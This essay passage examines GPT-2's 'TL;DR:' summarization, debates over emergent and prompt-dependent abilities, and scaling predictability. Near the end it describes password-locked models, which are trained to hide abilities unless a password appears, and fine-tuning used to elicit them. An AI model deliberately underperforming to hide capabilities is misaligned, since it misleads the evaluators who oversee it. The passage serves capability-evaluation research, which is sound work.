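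A small benefit is harder to rule out. An extra 3 points on 15% of the articles, as in CoQA, would raise the overall average by 0.45, slightly more than GPT-2's lead of 0.42 over three random sentences. CoQA measures answers rather than summaries, so the comparison is loose, but the lead is small enough that familiarity with some of the stories could account for it. Familiarity is much less likely to explain the gain of more than 6 points from adding "TL;DR:", since the articles were the same with and without the prompt.

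### From found cue to training template

Developers later began to teach the cue on purpose. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* introduced T0, a model that its developers fine-tuned on many existing datasets after rewriting the examples as prompts. In their "TL;DR:" template, the correct output after the cue is the human-written summary. GPT-2 could only have come across this kind of example by chance. T0's developers used the term "zero-shot" only for types of task that they had left out of the fine-tuning, so it did not apply to summarization, which they had included.

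## Whether the ability was emergent or unforeseen

Nobody at OpenAI taught GPT-2 what to write after "TL;DR:", and people often call abilities like this emergent. The word can describe at least four kinds of ability: those that training produces without anyone designing them, those that large models have and small ones lack, those that nobody predicted, and those that a model already has but nobody has noticed. An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another, as when engineers correctly forecast an ability they never designed.

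### Produced by training, not by design

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models, calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". GPT-2's summarizing fits this definition because, unlike See and colleagues' summarizer, GPT-2 had no component, training objective or labelled data for the task.

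The definition still fits even if WebText contained many "TL;DR" summaries, since the people who wrote them weren't trying to teach a language model. OpenAI's one relevant design choice was to collect text varied enough to demonstrate many tasks, and training determined which of those tasks GPT-2 learned.

Almost everything GPT-2 could do was emergent in this sense, including writing grammatical English. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the model, lists this as one of its strengths in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). Engineers hadn't written rules about boats, animals or eclipses, yet GPT-2 could often supply the word "eclipse" for the moon blocking the sun. The fact that an ability was emergent in this sense is therefore little evidence of whether it was sudden or surprising.

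### Sudden or gradual

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it.

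Three-digit addition in GPT-3 is a standard example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

Radford and colleagues describe a different pattern for GPT-2. They tested all four of their models on several tasks, including summarization, and report that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". If N is the number of parameters, a log-linear trend has the form

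score = a + b × log₂(N)

Each doubling of the model's size then adds the same number of points, b. They also call their results much noisier than those of earlier scaling research, so this is only a rough description.

The GPT-2 models' accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose steadily with size, from 46.0% in the smallest model to 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% in the larger ones. The sizes aren't exact doublings, but the gains work out at about 6, 4 and 3 points per doubling, so progress slowed somewhat, with no sudden jump.

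The half-sized model in Ziegler and colleagues' follow-up scored an R-AVG of 20.6 on summarization, only 0.8 points below the full GPT-2. The settings differed, so the gap is a rough estimate of the effect of size, but summarization seems to have improved gradually as the model grew.

The choice of baseline can make such a small difference look like a new ability. Three random sentences score 20.98, which is between the two models' scores. If the only test were whether a model beat random sentences, the smaller model would fail and the larger one would pass, although their scores were nearly the same.

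Factual questions come closer to Wei and colleagues' definition. GPT-2 had to answer these without a passage to consult. The smallest model got no more than 1.0% right, which a program could match by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. The full model got 4.1%. Radford and colleagues say that on question answering and translation, language models begin to beat trivial baselines only when they are large enough. Still, the gain to 4.1% is much smaller than GPT-3's jump in addition.

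### How the metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten words, and a model gets each word right with probability p, independently of the others. The average score will be p¹⁰ if the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and p if it gives credit for each correct word.

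| Chance of getting each word right | Average share of neighbouring pairs right | Chance of getting all ten words right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 49% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 81% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily down the first column, but on the all-or-nothing test it seems unable to do the task at 50% and then seems to acquire the ability quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the sharp jumps became smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right choice highest.

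ROUGE gives partial credit, so it is unlikely to create a jump of this kind. A sudden jump in ROUGE would therefore be better evidence of a real change than a jump in exact matches. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words and should rise only slightly more steeply than ROUGE-1, as the middle column suggests.

But a smooth ROUGE curve could hide a jump in a measure readers care about more, such as whether the whole summary is true. In Ziegler and colleagues' follow-up, training on article-summary pairs raised the share of fully accurate summaries from 20% to 63%. If each summary made three independent claims, raising the accuracy of single claims from about 58% to 86% would produce that change. A reader who needs a fully accurate summary would notice a large improvement, even though the model had improved only moderately on each claim. Schaeffer and colleagues explain how such jumps arise, but the jumps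 can still matter to people who use the model.

### What OpenAI expected

Radford and colleagues ran the zero-shot tests to check their speculation that a large enough model would learn tasks from its training text. They already had some evidence from earlier work. Other researchers had trained a model to write Wikipedia articles and found that it had learned to translate names between languages. Radford and colleagues describe this finding as an inspiration for their work. Language models had also shown some ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative and to reason about everyday situations.

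In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it expected summarization and the other tasks to improve further with more data and computing power, because they are part of predicting text in general. It added that others had published similar hypotheses.

OpenAI describes the results as surprising in both the announcement and the paper's conclusion. The researchers expected a large model to begin learning tasks from text, but they did not predict which tasks it would learn or how well, so the results could still surprise them. They also published this expectation together with the results, when a hypothesis can easily sound firmer than it was. The training data is better evidence of what they expected, because they had to choose it before training the model.

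Translation surprised the researchers more. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, although they had removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 MB of French in the 40 GB of text. Earlier systems that learned to translate without paired sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French.

The filter left in French quoted on English pages, which partly explains the result. Radford and colleagues also credit GPT-2's strong command of English. When translating into English, the model could recognize some of the French words and use its knowledge of English to produce a plausible sentence. It had no such advantage when writing French, and from English to French it scored only 5 BLEU, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution with an automatically learned dictionary.

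The French result is thus a better example of an unforeseen ability than the summaries. It also shows how such surprises can happen, since even the people who had filtered the data didn't fully know what was left in it. The ability was modest. GPT-2 beat several earlier systems that had learned without paired sentences, but it fell short of the best such system, which scored 33.5.

### Waiting for the right prompt

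A model might also have an ability that goes unnoticed because nobody has given it the right prompt. GPT-2's result partly supports this idea. Its R-AVG fell by 6.4 points without "TL;DR:", so a tester who only let the model continue each article would have underestimated its ability to summarize.

GPT-2's summarization with "TL;DR:" is a weak example of an accidental discovery, because OpenAI was looking for summarization and used an abbreviation that people already put before summaries. A stronger example would be a model that had failed ordinary tests of an ability until someone tried a new prompt.

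Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) came much closer to this in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 17.7% of them. When they added "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7%. The added sentence contained no information about the problems, but it led the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Anyone who had tested the model only with the plain questions would have greatly underestimated its ability to solve them.

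### The argument about hidden abilities

Some people who worry about AI safety connect these observations in an argument:

1. General pretraining gives models abilities that nobody specified.
2. Some of these abilities appear only under the right prompt.
3. A fixed list of tests therefore can't show what a model is unable to do.
4. Larger models may have dangerous abilities that their testers have missed.

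GPT-2's summaries, though poor, are fair evidence that pretraining produces abilities nobody specified. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, emphasized such abilities in the week after the announcement. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he mentions that GPT-2 can summarize longer works, but he doesn't mention the prompt OpenAI used. A machine learning researcher then wrote to him that GPT-2 was just a pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied, in an essay that also appeared on the SSC Podcast (2019), that people do the same, only blending their experience more finely.

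The essay *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence* says of the model's skills, "These faculties are untaught", and gives the examples of counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry. "Untaught" is accurate in the sense that nobody set out to teach GPT-2 these skills, but the model did have examples to learn from, because web pages contain plenty of counting and poetry, as well as summaries marked "TL;DR".

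Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, mentions summarization as one of the ordinary language tasks that GPT-2 learned. But his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) relies much more on GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Branwen calls this ability unpredicted, but stresses that GPT-3's error in predicting text kept falling with size much as researchers had forecast. He also writes that GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests would not have led people to expect its creative writing. If he is right, researchers can forecast how well a model will predict text without knowing what it will be able to do.

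GPT-2 provides some evidence that some abilities need the right prompt, and Kojima and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. A failed test therefore shows only that a model did not do a task under the conditions tested, since an untried prompt might work. But if a thorough search for prompts finds none that work, that is still evidence that the ability is absent or hard to use.

Testers can also fine-tune a model to bring out what it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Testers who fine-tune are therefore less likely to miss an ability, provided they know which one to look for. GPT-2, by contrast,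 improved at summarizing after fine-tuning on many thousands of article-summary pairs, so much of the gain may have been new learning.

The "TL;DR:" test gives almost no support to the claim about dangerous abilities in larger models. Summarizing news is harmless, GPT-2 seems to have improved at it gradually, and the researchers found the ability because they were looking for it. OpenAI did hold back the full model in February 2019 over possible misuse, but it worried mainly that people would use an ability it had already seen, writing convincing text, for misleading news, impersonation and spam. The announcement mentions more briefly uses that the company couldn't yet anticipate.

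Ganguli and colleagues argue more directly that a large model's overall error is predictable but its specific abilities are not, and that developers may not know about a harmful ability until someone happens to enter the right input. Their main examples of sudden change are GPT-3's arithmetic and later models' results in programming and general knowledge, not GPT-2's summaries. These examples make it plausible that a harmful ability could also appear without warning, but to show that a particular model has one, testers would need evidence about that model and that ability.

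Marcus disputes an earlier step in the argument by denying that GPT-2's fluent output showed any real understanding. His article doesn't discuss summarization. He gave the model short situations to complete, and it wrote that two trophies and one more made five. It was right about 20.6% of the time on a set of such problems he devised. He concluded that prediction is not the same as understanding, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

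His examples are a good reason to distrust GPT-2, and they match the unsupported statements in its summaries. They are weaker evidence about what larger models of the same kind could do. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, used the same basic approach and could usually add three-digit numbers. An unreliable ability can still be dangerous if someone can run the model many times and keep the best result.

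### Attempts to predict abilities

Abilities are still hard to predict even when every test gives partial credit. Schaeffer and others explained one difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a multiple-choice test, a model's accuracy depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, it will choose correctly when three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has 0.5. A forecaster must therefore predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as the model grows, which is harder than predicting its overall error.

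*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores change with scale and found a regular, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores might jump, get worse or vary too much to fit a simple curve, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new task will show a log-linear trend like the one that Radford and colleagues reported.

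Chance in training can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size several times from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that learned the task well and one that hardly learned it. As the models grew, the share of successful runs changed gradually, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. OpenAI compared four GPT-2 models, one of each size, so it could not have separated the effect of size from that of a lucky or unlucky run.
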